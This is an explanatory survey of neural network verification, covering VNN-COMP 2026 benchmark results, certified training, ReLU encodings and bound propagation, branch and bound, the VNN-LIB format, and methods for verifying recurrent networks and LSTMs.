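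The rewritten network has somewhat more parameters, but the increase does not cause the difficulty, because adding the same number of stable neurons would create no new cases.

The 2026 benchmark mixes original and rewritten problems from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and allows three times as long for the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, NeuralSAT solved 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52. These results suggest that the best tools can solve problems with the added neurons if they have enough time, but the totals combine both kinds of problem, so they don't measure how much the rewriting slowed each tool down.

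### Training and certified accuracy

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose. Certified training calculates guaranteed bounds on the outputs for every input in a set around each training image, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. This favours weights that keep the bounds tight.

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. Standard accuracy counts only correct answers on unchanged images. Comparing the two requires a stated ε. An ε of 2/255 lets each colour value move by up to two of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum.

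Kaulen trained six convolutional classifiers in this way for the benchmark Challenging Certified Training and describes their certified robustness as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has larger layers.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
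|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Kaulen had trained the networks to be verifiable, but 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) still timed out. These queries used about 35 days of computing time in total.

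The two wide CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, but the one trained for the larger ε had less than a tenth as many timeouts. This is partly because it misclassifies more images, and misclassified images take no effort to settle. But even among correctly classified images, only 2.3% timed out, compared with 16.8% for the other network, probably because training for a larger ε favors tight bounds more strongly. It also reduced standard accuracy to 58%, from 85%.

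Timeouts also make certified accuracy hard to interpret, because an image whose query times out counts as a failure even if the network is robust around it. For ε = 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 66%, compared with 60% for the wide version. If the networks were robust in every query that timed out, the figures would be about 73% for the ordinary network and 75% for the wide one.

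For the competition, Kaulen chose ten queries per network, favouring difficult ones. Of the 60 instances, 18 had timed out in his own runs and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. With an average of six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved none of the properties.

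## Why research centres on feed-forward networks with piecewise-linear activations

Most of the benchmarks described so far consist of feed-forward ReLU networks. Ladner and colleagues list the network types in 25 benchmarks from 2026. Sixteen contain only continuous piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU and max pooling, and account for 2,619 of the 3,358 instances (78%). None of the 25 includes a recurrent network.

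Research centres on these networks mainly because fixing every unstable ReLU as on or off leaves a linear problem, and good methods for linear problems have existed for decades. Competition rules, the file format and benchmark design may have reinforced the preference.

### Two linear cases

A ReLU with input x and output y always meets one of two conditions:

- it is on, with x ≥ 0 and y = x;
- it is off, with x ≤ 0 and y = 0.

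ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged. Both pieces are linear, as are the weighted sums between the activation functions. Researchers can therefore write a whole ReLU network, together with the allowed inputs and the opposite of the claim they want to verify, as linear constraints joined by "and" and "or". SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers search for numbers that satisfy such a formula. Any numbers they find are a counterexample, and if no such numbers exist, the claim is true. The sigmoid has no exact description of this kind, because no part of its curve is straight.

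A feed-forward network also gives a fixed number of constraints. For a recurrent network, the number grows with the length of the sequence.

Mixed-integer solvers, which handle linear problems where some variables must be whole numbers, offer another route. Suppose x can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and requires:

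- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x;
- y ≤ u·a;
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = x when a is 1 and y = 0 when a is 0. The value of a therefore determines whether the ReLU is on or off, and the solver has to set this value for every unstable ReLU.

If the solver may also set a to fractions between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear one that needs no case distinctions. The price is that y is no longer exact. It only has to satisfy

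- y ≥ 0,
- y ≥ x,
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are the two pieces of the ReLU, and the third joins their ends. This triangle relaxation is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, where convex means that the region has no dents or holes.

### One function, three methods

Consider the function

r(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, for x in [−1, 1].

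The first two terms form a small network that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use as a running example in *Reluplex*. Its output always equals its input, so r(x), the output minus the input, is always 0. Suppose a verifier has to prove that r(x) < 0.1 for every x.

For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds each term of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x separately. ReLU(x) is at most 1, −ReLU(−x) is at most 0 and −x is at most 1, so the upper bound is 2. No single x reaches all three values, since the first requires x = 1 and the last requires x = −1, but interval arithmetic does not account for this.

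The triangle relaxation keeps x in the calculation. With l = −1 and u = 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, while ReLU(−x) is at least 0 and at least −x. For positive x, r(x) is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x, or (1 − x)/2. For negative x, it is at most (x + 1)/2 + x − x, or (x + 1)/2. Both expressions are largest at x = 0, which gives an upper bound of 0.5, much lower than 2 but still too high to prove the claim.

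Splitting at x = 0 removes the error. For x ≥ 0, the function is x − 0 − x = 0, and for x ≤ 0, it is 0 − (−x) − x = 0. The upper bound is 0 in both cases, which proves the claim. One split was enough because both ReLUs switch at the same point. In a larger network, each unstable ReLU may need its own split.

### Bound propagation

A linear programming solver can compute the triangle bound for any ReLU network, but doing so for every neuron of a large network takes a long time. CROWN, which α,β-CROWN is named after, simplifies the triangle further by keeping the upper line and replacing the two lower lines with a single bound, y ≥ αx, whose slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

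In the example, this gives

r(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx − x = 0.5 + (α − 0.5)x.

The upper bound on [−1, 1] is 1 with a slope of 0 or 1, but falls to 0.5 with a slope of 0.5, because the term in x disappears. That is as good as the triangle's bound. α-CROWN, an improved version of the method, adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the bound. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still sound if the adjustment stops early, though less precise.

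For networks with many layers, the calculation runs backwards from the output. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Let h(x) be a number that must stay positive, such as the lead of the correct class over another. The verifier writes h as a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs, then replaces each output with a linear bound in terms of the layer before. Where the coefficient is positive, it uses the lower line, and where the coefficient is negative, it uses the upper line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain:

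h(x) ≥ A₁x₁ + … + Aₙxₙ + c.

If each input may differ from its given value by at most ε, the minimum of the right-hand side is its value at the given inputs minus ε(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|). The first proof by hand used the same step, where the signs of two weights determined which corner of the input set to check.

All of the error in this procedure comes from unstable ReLUs. Weighted sums add none, because a linear function is its own linear bound. The verifier needs the limits l and u for each ReLU before it can draw the lines. It usually gets them by running the same calculation with each earlier layer treated as the output, so a deep network requires many backward passes.

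Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast. Other tools follow sets of values forwards through the network instead. PyRAT, for example, uses zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides that record how the values of different neurons depend on each other. Weighted sums map a zonotope exactly onto another zonotope, so here too the activation functions cause the loss of precision.

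### Branch and bound

Albarghouthi's textbook divides verification into constraint-based methods, which are exact but slow, and abstraction-based methods, which are fast but approximate. Branch and bound combines the strengths of both. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if these prove the claim. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron and creates one subproblem for each side of the split. It computes new bounds for both, discards any subproblem for which the bounds prove the claim, and returns the others to a pool for further splitting. The whole claim is proven when the pool is empty.

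A split adds a constraint on a neuron inside the network, for instance that its input z is at least 0. This often excludes part of the input set, but the excluded part rarely has a convenient shape. β-CROWN handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable number β ≥ 0. It bounds h − βz instead of h over the original input set, which is a simple box. Wherever z ≥ 0, h − βz is no larger than h, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on h in the new subproblem.

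The subproblems are independent, so a GPU can process many at once, and the tool adjusts the number to the available memory. With ReLU, the splitting also ends eventually, because each split makes one more neuron linear, and no relaxation error remains once every unstable neuron has been split. Every claim can therefore be settled in principle, though this may take far too many splits to be practical.

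This approach has succeeded in the competition. Brix and colleagues report that every team used only CPUs in 2020, but the three leading tools of 2022 all ran on GPUs and used branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues name linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound as the best-performing approach of 2026. Because the approach works best on piecewise-linear networks, its success gave researchers another reason to study them.

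### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

In 2017, specialised tools could verify only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Some earlier work had avoided case distinctions by considering only input sets so small that every ReLU was stable. Researchers could encode the cases for a general SMT solver, but Katz and colleagues report that the solver often had to check them one by one. For 300 ReLUs, that could mean about 2 × 10^90 subproblems.

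The tool Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Simplex starts with values that may violate some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex handles ReLUs the same way. It represents each ReLU by an input variable and an output variable, and temporarily allows the output value to differ from the ReLU of the input value.

In the example above, Reluplex would look for an x with r(x) ≥ 0.1. It might begin with x = 0 and set the output of the first ReLU to 0.1. This satisfies the inequality, but the ReLU's output should be 0 when x = 0. Raising x to 0.1 fixes the ReLU, but then r(x) is 0 again. Repairs can keep undoing each other in this way, and Reluplex then splits the ReLU into its two cases. Here both cases contradict the inequality, which proves no such x exists. In the experiments, many ReLUs never needed a split, which reduced the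 search by a factor of ten or more.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs. Among other things, they proved that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away and that the networks are locally robust around certain inputs. The networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could verify.

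Besides being convenient, ReLUs were already very common in practice, as Katz and colleagues note, so a method restricted to them covered many of the networks in use at the time.

ACAS Xu then became a standard test. It has real engineering requirements, and its networks are small enough for almost any tool to load. The competition's 186 instances cover four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each. In 2026, ACAS Xu networks appeared in four of the 30 benchmarks: the original, its two new variants and ReluSplitter, which uses them as raw material.

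Three tools solved all 186 instances in 2026, proving 139 properties and falsifying 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 instances in the published list, whereas some of the original runs took days. The benchmark therefore no longer separates the best tools from each other, only from weaker ones such as SuperSimple, which does not split and solved only half of the instances.

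Success on ACAS Xu is also weak evidence that a verifier can handle networks with many inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. PyRAT splits input ranges for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones.

### Who chooses the benchmarks

The voting rule looks like a source of bias, because a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and teams have little reason to vote for networks their tools can't read. Benchmarks with fewer votes go to the extended track, which has its own ranking.

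The 2026 vote does not show a clear bias against other activation functions. Nine of the 25 benchmarks with listed network types contain a smooth function, such as the sigmoid, or the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1. Eight of these nine are in the regular track. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track, including both ACAS Xu variants, were available only in a new file format. Tool support for the format probably mattered more than the type of network.

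The scoring system rewards versatility. Every benchmark counts equally, so a tool that handles only ReLU loses all the points for several of them. Bright, a University of Kent tool that supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, came seventh out of thirteen on the regular track, with 1,000.5 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344. However, Brix and colleagues warn that the effort of supporting every benchmark may discourage new teams from taking part.

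Voters can only choose from the benchmarks people propose, and many proposers also develop verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 30 benchmarks of 2026, one of them jointly with researchers at Northeastern University. Because such proposers know what verifiers can do, their benchmarks are likely to stay within reach of existing methods. The same team also proposed the ViT benchmark to encourage work on transformers, so tool developers' influence does not always favour simple networks.

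### Networks adapted to the tools

Some benchmark proposers say they changed their networks to make verification easier. For example, NN4Sys uses a single network in place of a tree, and other proposers reduced the YOLO detector and simplified the ViT transformers. LSNC-ReLU approximates the drone's motion with a small network, which also keeps trigonometric functions out of the problem.

MetaRoom simplifies the specification. The original question was whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly along or around one axis. The benchmark replaces that movement with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, which turns one variable into 5,376 and includes many images that no camera movement could produce. A proof for this larger set also covers the real images, but a counterexample may be an image that would never occur.

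The networks in another benchmark, Collins RUL CNN, estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings taken over time. They are convolutional networks that take a fixed time window as a single input, although a recurrent network would be a natural choice for such data. This design suits the verification tools well, but the proposers do not give tool support as their reason, and convolutional networks are a reasonable choice for short windows anyway. The example is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks are tailored to the tools.

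Adaptation can also make a network more complicated. The Dist Shift benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises a handwritten digit after a realistic distortion. Upper and lower limits on pixel values describe such distortions badly, so the benchmark places an image generator in front of the classifier and lets the generator's inputs vary. The combined network is harder to analyse than the classifier alone, but the specification is closer to what a user would want to know.

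### What VNN-LIB could not express

The competition uses ONNX files to describe networks and VNN-LIB files to describe specifications. VNN-LIB does not require ReLU or any other particular activation function, so it cannot directly explain the preference for piecewise-linear networks. But version 1.0 of VNN-LIB limited the questions researchers could ask about a network.

Version 1.0 had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and these programs differed in what they accepted. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also could not express linear relations between quantities, or properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. For example, monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never lead to a smaller output, compares two runs of the same network, so a proposer would have to build a single network containing two copies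 of the original.

In two benchmarks, such limits changed the networks themselves. LinearizeNN compares a network's output with a linear function of its input. The benchmark's proposers could not express this comparison in VNN-LIB 1.0, so they added a connection that carries the inputs to the output layer and another layer that computes the linear function.

In ml4acopf, a network predicts how to run an electrical power system, and the specification limits how far the prediction may violate physical constraints. These constraints contain sines and cosines, which the specification format did not support, so the proposers added the constraints to the network as a second component. The predicting component contains only weighted sums and ReLUs.

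Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and a system of data types. It supports nonlinear operations and specifications with several networks. In version 1.0, a specification gets part of its meaning from an ONNX file, but the ONNX standard describes its operations informally and keeps changing. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) introduces a "network theory", an abstract statement of the minimum that any network format must define, so that the meaning of a specification no longer depends on a particular version of ONNX.

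Specifications that include two networks could also be useful for large models. For example, they could be used to check whether a compressed model always gives nearly the same output as the original, but proving this for a large model would still be a separate problem.

Version 2.0 of the format has so far had little effect on the choice of networks. Every benchmark in the regular track still comes in both versions, and tools fell back on version 1.0 when they did not support something in the newer one. In the new monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 from 2027, which should make it easier to see whether better specifications lead to different networks.

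### Feed-forward networks as controllers

The preference for feed-forward networks extends beyond VNN-COMP. ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for systems that change over time, has a category for neural networks that control machines. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) defines the controller as a feed-forward network. The category kept the same twelve benchmarks as in 2025.

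The controllers are small. One, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead, has five layers of 20 neurons. Another benchmark, related to ACAS Xu, uses nine ReLU networks to produce climb and descend advisories for pilots. Each network has three inputs and about 1,900 parameters.

These problems are difficult because the network and the machine influence each other. The car's controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so a claim about five seconds involves 50 runs of the network and the car's motion between them. An error in the bounds for one run widens the set of possible inputs for the next. This difficulty gives researchers a reason beyond convenience to study small feed-forward controllers, and many real controllers are also small.

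In a benchmark on stabilising a moving cart, two of the three controllers use the S-shaped functions sigmoid, in their hidden layers, and tanh, at the output. Tools can verify such networks without dividing neurons into linear cases. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, instead divides the machine's set of possible states, which works for smooth functions as well as ReLU. But the number of parts grows quickly with the number of inputs, so the method suits a controller with few measurements better than a network that takes images or text as input.

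### Beyond piecewise-linear functions

VNN-COMP has included smooth functions from the beginning. One of the five 2020 benchmarks used sigmoid and tanh networks, and the 2022 competition included an image network with softmax.

The best tools now do well on several benchmarks with smooth functions. In 2026, six tools solved all 72 instances of Dist Shift, which contains sigmoids. α,β-CROWN solved 66 of the 72 instances of YOLO and 68 of the 69 instances of ml4acopf, the latter with 62 proofs and six counterexamples. PyRAT solved only 40 instances of ml4acopf, so support for these functions is still less even across tools. The learned part of ml4acopf uses only ReLU, so its results are better evidence of how tools handle nonlinear constraints than of how they handle networks with smooth activations throughout.

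The traffic-sign networks differ because their sign function jumps at zero. It is constant on either side, so a split still makes it exactly linear. But a sign neuron's output changes from −1 to 1 however slightly its input crosses zero, whereas a ReLU's output would change very little. Narrowing the input range therefore does not tighten the relaxation until the neuron becomes stable. No tool proved any of the 45 properties in 2026, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so at most nine could be true.

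Shi and colleagues developed GenBaB, now part of α,β-CROWN, to extend branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. This is difficult because splitting a smooth function reduces the error without removing it. One measure of the error is the area between the lines that bound the function from above and below. For a ReLU on [−1, 1], this area is 1. Splitting at 0 reduces it to 0, while splitting at 0.5 leaves at least 0.375, so 0 is the only sensible place to split.

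For the square function y = x² on the same range, the best lines are y = 1 and y = 0, with an area of 2 between them. Splitting at 0 reduces the total area to 0.5, and halving both parts again reduces it to 0.125. Each round of halving divides the error by four, but the error never reaches zero. If a claim holds with some margin, enough splits will make the error smaller than the margin. If the margin is zero, the process may never end. With smooth functions, the verifier therefore can't guarantee an answer, even with unlimited time, but it can still prove many useful claims.

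The best place to split a smooth function depends on its shape and on the current range, and the middle is often a poor choice. Before verification starts, GenBaB therefore goes through a grid of possible ranges, finds the splitting point that minimises the area between the function's upper and lower bounds for each range, and stores the results in a table. During verification, it looks up the nearest range. The table is specific to a model, but the verifier can reuse it for any number of inputs, so the time spent building it hardly matters.

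GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Trying every candidate would take too long, so it uses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each split would improve the result. The estimate can cover several operations at once. In some networks, the same value enters both a multiplication and a tanh function, and splitting its range tightens the bounds for both.

The effect is largest for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, GenBaB raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. The remaining 40% may include false properties, so they are not necessarily failures of the verifier. The network has about 400 neurons, far fewer than the largest ReLU networks in VNN-COMP.

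GenBaB shows that branch and bound no longer strictly requires piecewise-linear functions. It also handles operations with two changing inputs, such as the product of two values that both depend on the network's input. Feed-forward ReLU networks only multiply values by fixed weights, so they have no such products, but transformers and LSTMs, a widely used type of recurrent network, depend on them.

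## What verifying recurrent networks and LSTMs requires

The state that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next is a list of numbers. In the simplest design, the state after step t is

hₜ = φ(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the new element, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, W and U are weights, b is a list of biases and φ is an activation function such as ReLU or tanh. The state starts at zero, and a final layer turns the last state into an answer.

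An LSTM (long short-term memory network) keeps two lists of numbers, a hidden state h and a cell state c, and uses gates to update them. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another number. With σ for the sigmoid, each step computes:

- the forget gate, fₜ = σ(W_f·xₜ + U_f·hₜ₋₁ + b_f);
- the input gate, iₜ = σ(W_i·xₜ + U_i·hₜ₋₁ + b_i);
- the output gate, oₜ = σ(W_o·xₜ + U_o·hₜ₋₁ + b_o);
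- the candidate, gₜ = tanh(W_g·xₜ + U_g·hₜ₋₁ + b_g);
- the new cell state, cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ;
- the new hidden state, hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ).

An LSTM's forget gate keeps the old cell state when it is near 1 and erases it when it is near 0. The loop makes every recurrent network harder to verify, and the products of gates and states make LSTMs harder still.

### Unrolling the loop

A verifier can remove a recurrent network's loop by unrolling it. For a sequence of T elements, this gives a feed-forward network that is T times as deep. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes unrolling as the only general method available at the time, and notes that sequences in real applications can have hundreds of elements.

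An unrolled recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so the parameter count is not a measure of the unrolled problem's size. If ten ReLUs are unstable at each of 20 steps, the unrolled network has 200 unstable ReLUs and up to 2^200 (about 10^60) on/off combinations.

Computing bounds also becomes slower. To bound the neurons at step t, a backward method such as CROWN must go back through all t steps. Doing this for every step in a sequence of length T takes 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2 passes through a single copy, which is 210 for 20 steps and 20,100 for 200.

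A proof for T = 20 steps does not apply to the 21st, and no choice of T covers sequences of unlimited length. This limit hardly matters for a classifier that accepts at most 20 words, but it matters for a controller that may run for weeks.

### How interval bounds grow on a rotation

Even without any activation function, a loop can ruin interval bounds. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, p and q, and each step turns the point (p, q) by 45 degrees around the origin:

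p′ = (p − q)/√2 and q′ = (p + q)/√2.

If p and q both start between −r and r, interval arithmetic bounds both p′ and q′ between −2r/√2 and 2r/√2, an interval √2 times as wide as before. Each later step starts from the wider intervals and multiplies their width by √2 again, so after 20 steps they are 2^10 = 1,024 times as wide as at the start.

The true set is a square that turns without growing. After 20 steps, or two and a half full turns, it covers the same points as at the start. The interval method overestimates this set because at each step it replaces the turned square with an upright box that encloses it. The box includes corners that no state can reach, and the next step turns these corners too.

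Linear bounds avoid the problem by expressing the state after 20 steps in terms of the starting values, so the rotations combine into a single half turn. Zonotopes avoid it by describing the square by its centre and the directions of its sides, which turn with each step. Both methods are exact for any number of purely linear steps.

Some of the error returns if each step also applies a nonlinear function such as tanh. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, two parallel lines can enclose tanh with an error of about 0.00008 on either side. For inputs between −1 and 1, the best such pair has an error of about 0.055, more than 600 times as large. The error from one step widens the input range of the next, which makes the error from tanh larger. With small input changes and few steps, the bounds may stay tight, but once they start to widen, they can become useless within a few more steps.

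### Why LSTM gates are harder than ReLU

ReLU and tanh take a single number, so a verifier can bound them with lines. An LSTM gate multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound the product with planes over a two-dimensional region.

If a gate a is between 0 and 1 and a value b is between −1 and 1, then a(b + 1) ≥ 0, which gives ab ≥ −a. Similarly, (1 − a)(1 − b) ≥ 0 gives ab ≥ a + b − 1. Together, these two planes are the tightest linear lower bounds on ab. At a = 0.5 and b = 0, the true product is 0, but both lower planes are at −0.5 and the corresponding upper planes are at 0.5.

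In general, the error at the centre of the region is the width of a's range multiplied by the width of b's range, divided by four. Each time the gate's range is halved, the error halves too but never reaches zero, whereas a single split makes a ReLU exactly linear on each side. A gate that stays between 0.95 and 1 for all allowed inputs causes an error of only 0.025, so a nearly fixed gate helps a verifier much as a stable ReLU does.

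The gate a is itself a sigmoid, so the functions to bound are σ(v)·z and σ(v)·tanh(z). A verifier could bound the sigmoid, the tanh and the product separately, but the errors would add up. Bounding the whole expression at once is tighter. However, according to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), nobody has a formula for the best bounding planes, so a verifier has to search for them numerically. An LSTM with 32 units computes three such products per unit at each step, or 1,344 over 14 steps.

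### POPQORN and the effect of sequence length

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) describe *POPQORN* as the first method with guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks, including LSTMs. For each product in the LSTM, the method uses gradient descent to search for an upper and a lower plane that bound it, then carries the linear bounds back from the output to the inputs. It repeats this for different sizes of input change, ε, to find the largest one for which the bounds prove that the answer stays the same.

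Ko and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, cutting the 784 pixels of each image into 4, 7 or 14 pieces that the network reads one after another. They also ran an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The true limit lies between the certified value and the smallest change the attack finds. The next table gives averages for LSTMs with 32 units when every pixel may change by up to ε. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

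| Steps | Parameters | Largest proven ε | ε found by the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 30,000 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | about 19,000 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | about 12,000 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The network with 14 steps is the smallest, because it reads fewer pixels at a time, but its proven ε is less than half that of the network with four steps. The attack needed a larger change to fool the 14-step network, so its lower proven ε is probably due to looser bounds rather than lower robustness. Width had little effect. With four steps, the proven ε was 0.0202 for 32 units and 0.0218 for 128.

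Calculating the bounds for 1,000 images took about four hours with four steps and a day with 14 steps, on a server with 16 Nvidia Tesla K80 GPUs. Current hardware would be much faster but would not tighten the bounds.

### PROVER and speech recognition

Ryou and colleagues built a tool, PROVER, that replaces the slow search for planes. It samples 100 points of the function, uses linear programming to find the plane that fits most closely beneath them, and then lowers that plane just enough to lie below the function everywhere. A formula gives the exact distance to lower it, so the bound is sound even though the plane was fitted to a sample.

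The plane that best fits a single product is not always the most useful for the whole proof, so PROVER computes five candidate planes for each bound and adjusts how it mixes them to suit the claim. In a small example with one LSTM cell, the claim was that one output always exceeds another. The best single planes gave a lower bound of −0.11 for the difference, and the mixtures gave 0.01, which proves the claim.

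On digit images split into seven pieces, with only the first piece allowed to change, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image. PROVER took 348 seconds with mixed planes and 65 seconds with single planes, and with both it proved larger changes safe than POPQORN did. The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images PROVER could certify when every pixel may change by up to 0.01.

| Steps | LSTM layers | Units per layer | Certified with single planes | Certified with mixed planes |
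|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% |

Going from four steps to seven worsened the results more than making the network four times as wide or, with mixed planes, three times as deep. The network in each row was trained separately, so some of the difference may come from training, but the pattern agrees with the POPQORN results.

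PROVER also handled an LSTM with four layers of 256 units that recognises activities such as walking from motion-sensor data. Its upper three layers alone have almost 1.6 million parameters, so by 2020 verifiers could handle LSTMs the size of a typical VNN-COMP network.

The speech results need more caution because they cover only tiny changes to the sound, not background noise. PROVER certified 46% of the tested recordings for a network that recognises 35 spoken words, with changes of −100 decibels relative to the recording, so each sample of the sound wave may change by at most 1/100,000 of the loudest sample. A 16-bit audio file has 32,768 levels on each side of zero, so the allowed change is smaller than a single level and such a file could not store it.

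For a network that recognises ten spoken digits, the changes were larger. PROVER's single-plane version certified 70% of recordings at −80 decibels, or about three levels of a 16-bit file. Before the LSTM reads a recording, a fixed calculation that includes squares and logarithms turns the sound wave into frequencies. When Ryou and colleagues used plain intervals for the squares and logarithms, the certified share fell to 20%.

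Sequence length also matters in *STR-Cert* (2024), which concerns networks that read text in photographs. It compares a transformer that predicts all the letters in parallel with two models that use LSTMs to predict them one by one. As the allowed change to the image grew, the share of images certified fell more steeply for the LSTM models. Longer words make the unrolled LSTM deeper but do not add layers to the transformer. This advantage depends on predicting the letters in parallel, which a language model that writes its answer word by word does not do.

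### Replaced and deleted words

Specifying robustness with a small ε does not suit text well. Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. POPQORN can prove that a question classifier's prediction stays the same when one word's embedding changes by at most ε. But there may be no other word's embedding within that distance, and then the proof does not cover any actual change of wording.

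Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, instead let the user list the allowed edits. For example, the user may allow "movie" to be replaced by "film" or "movies", and "to" or "the" to be deleted. Each word with one alternative can double the number of variants, so 20 such words can produce more than a million sentences.

Their method, ARC, covers all these sentences without processing each one separately. Variants that begin with the same words have the same LSTM state after those words, so ARC computes that state only once. Where several words are possible, it encloses their embeddings in a box. Where different edits lead to the same place in the sentence, it merges their states. For a fixed list of edits, the number of LSTM steps then grows only linearly with sentence length.

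This merging loses precision. If one edit leads to a state between 1 and 2 and another to a state between 10 and 12, ARC continues with the interval from 1 to 12, even though no sentence can produce most of the values in it. ARC also uses interval arithmetic throughout, so it has the weakness shown in the rotation example. Zhang and colleagues compensate by training the network so that its interval bounds stay tight.

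An earlier experiment suggests that such training can work over several steps. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) used interval bounds to train an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM's certified accuracy was 100% on 1,000 test sequences.

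To solve this task, the LSTM had to store the first word and ignore the others, for instance by keeping its input gates almost closed. Interval bounds therefore do not have to grow, because training can favour weights that prevent it. But the sequences had only three to ten words, and the task was unusually easy because the network could ignore the words in the middle, which most language tasks require it to use.

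### Invariants instead of unrolling

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Programmers have long used invariants to prove claims about loops, and Jacoby and colleagues apply them to recurrent networks.

Their running example is a network with one unit, hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), whose inputs lie between −3 and 3. The claim is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. A suitable invariant is that the state before step t is at most 3(t − 1). This holds before the first step because the state starts at 0. If it holds before step t, the state after that step is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds before step t + 1. After five steps, the state is at most 15, which proves the claim.

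Both parts of this proof concern a single step, so an ordinary verifier can handle them. It receives one copy of the network, with the old state and the step number as extra inputs, and the invariant limits the old state. These additions barely enlarge the network, however long the sequence is.

Finding an invariant is the difficult part. No program can do this for every loop, so Jacoby and colleagues search only for bounds that change linearly with time. Their tool loosens a proposed bound if it is false and tightens it if it is true but too weak to prove the claim. When several units influence each other, a new bound for one can invalidate the bounds for the others, so the tool uses a mixed-integer solver to find bounds that all hold at once.

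On a small network with 180 steps, this took 2.5 seconds, whereas an unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. The main experiment used six ReLU networks that identify a speaker from a voice sample. Each had about 220 neurons, with only two to eight memory neurons per recurrent layer. Testing 25 inputs per network at each sequence length from 2 to 20 steps gave 2,850 queries. The tool proved 1,919 of them (67%), usually within seconds, and left 931 undecided. It succeeded less often on longer sequences because the linear bounds kept growing while the actual states often did not.

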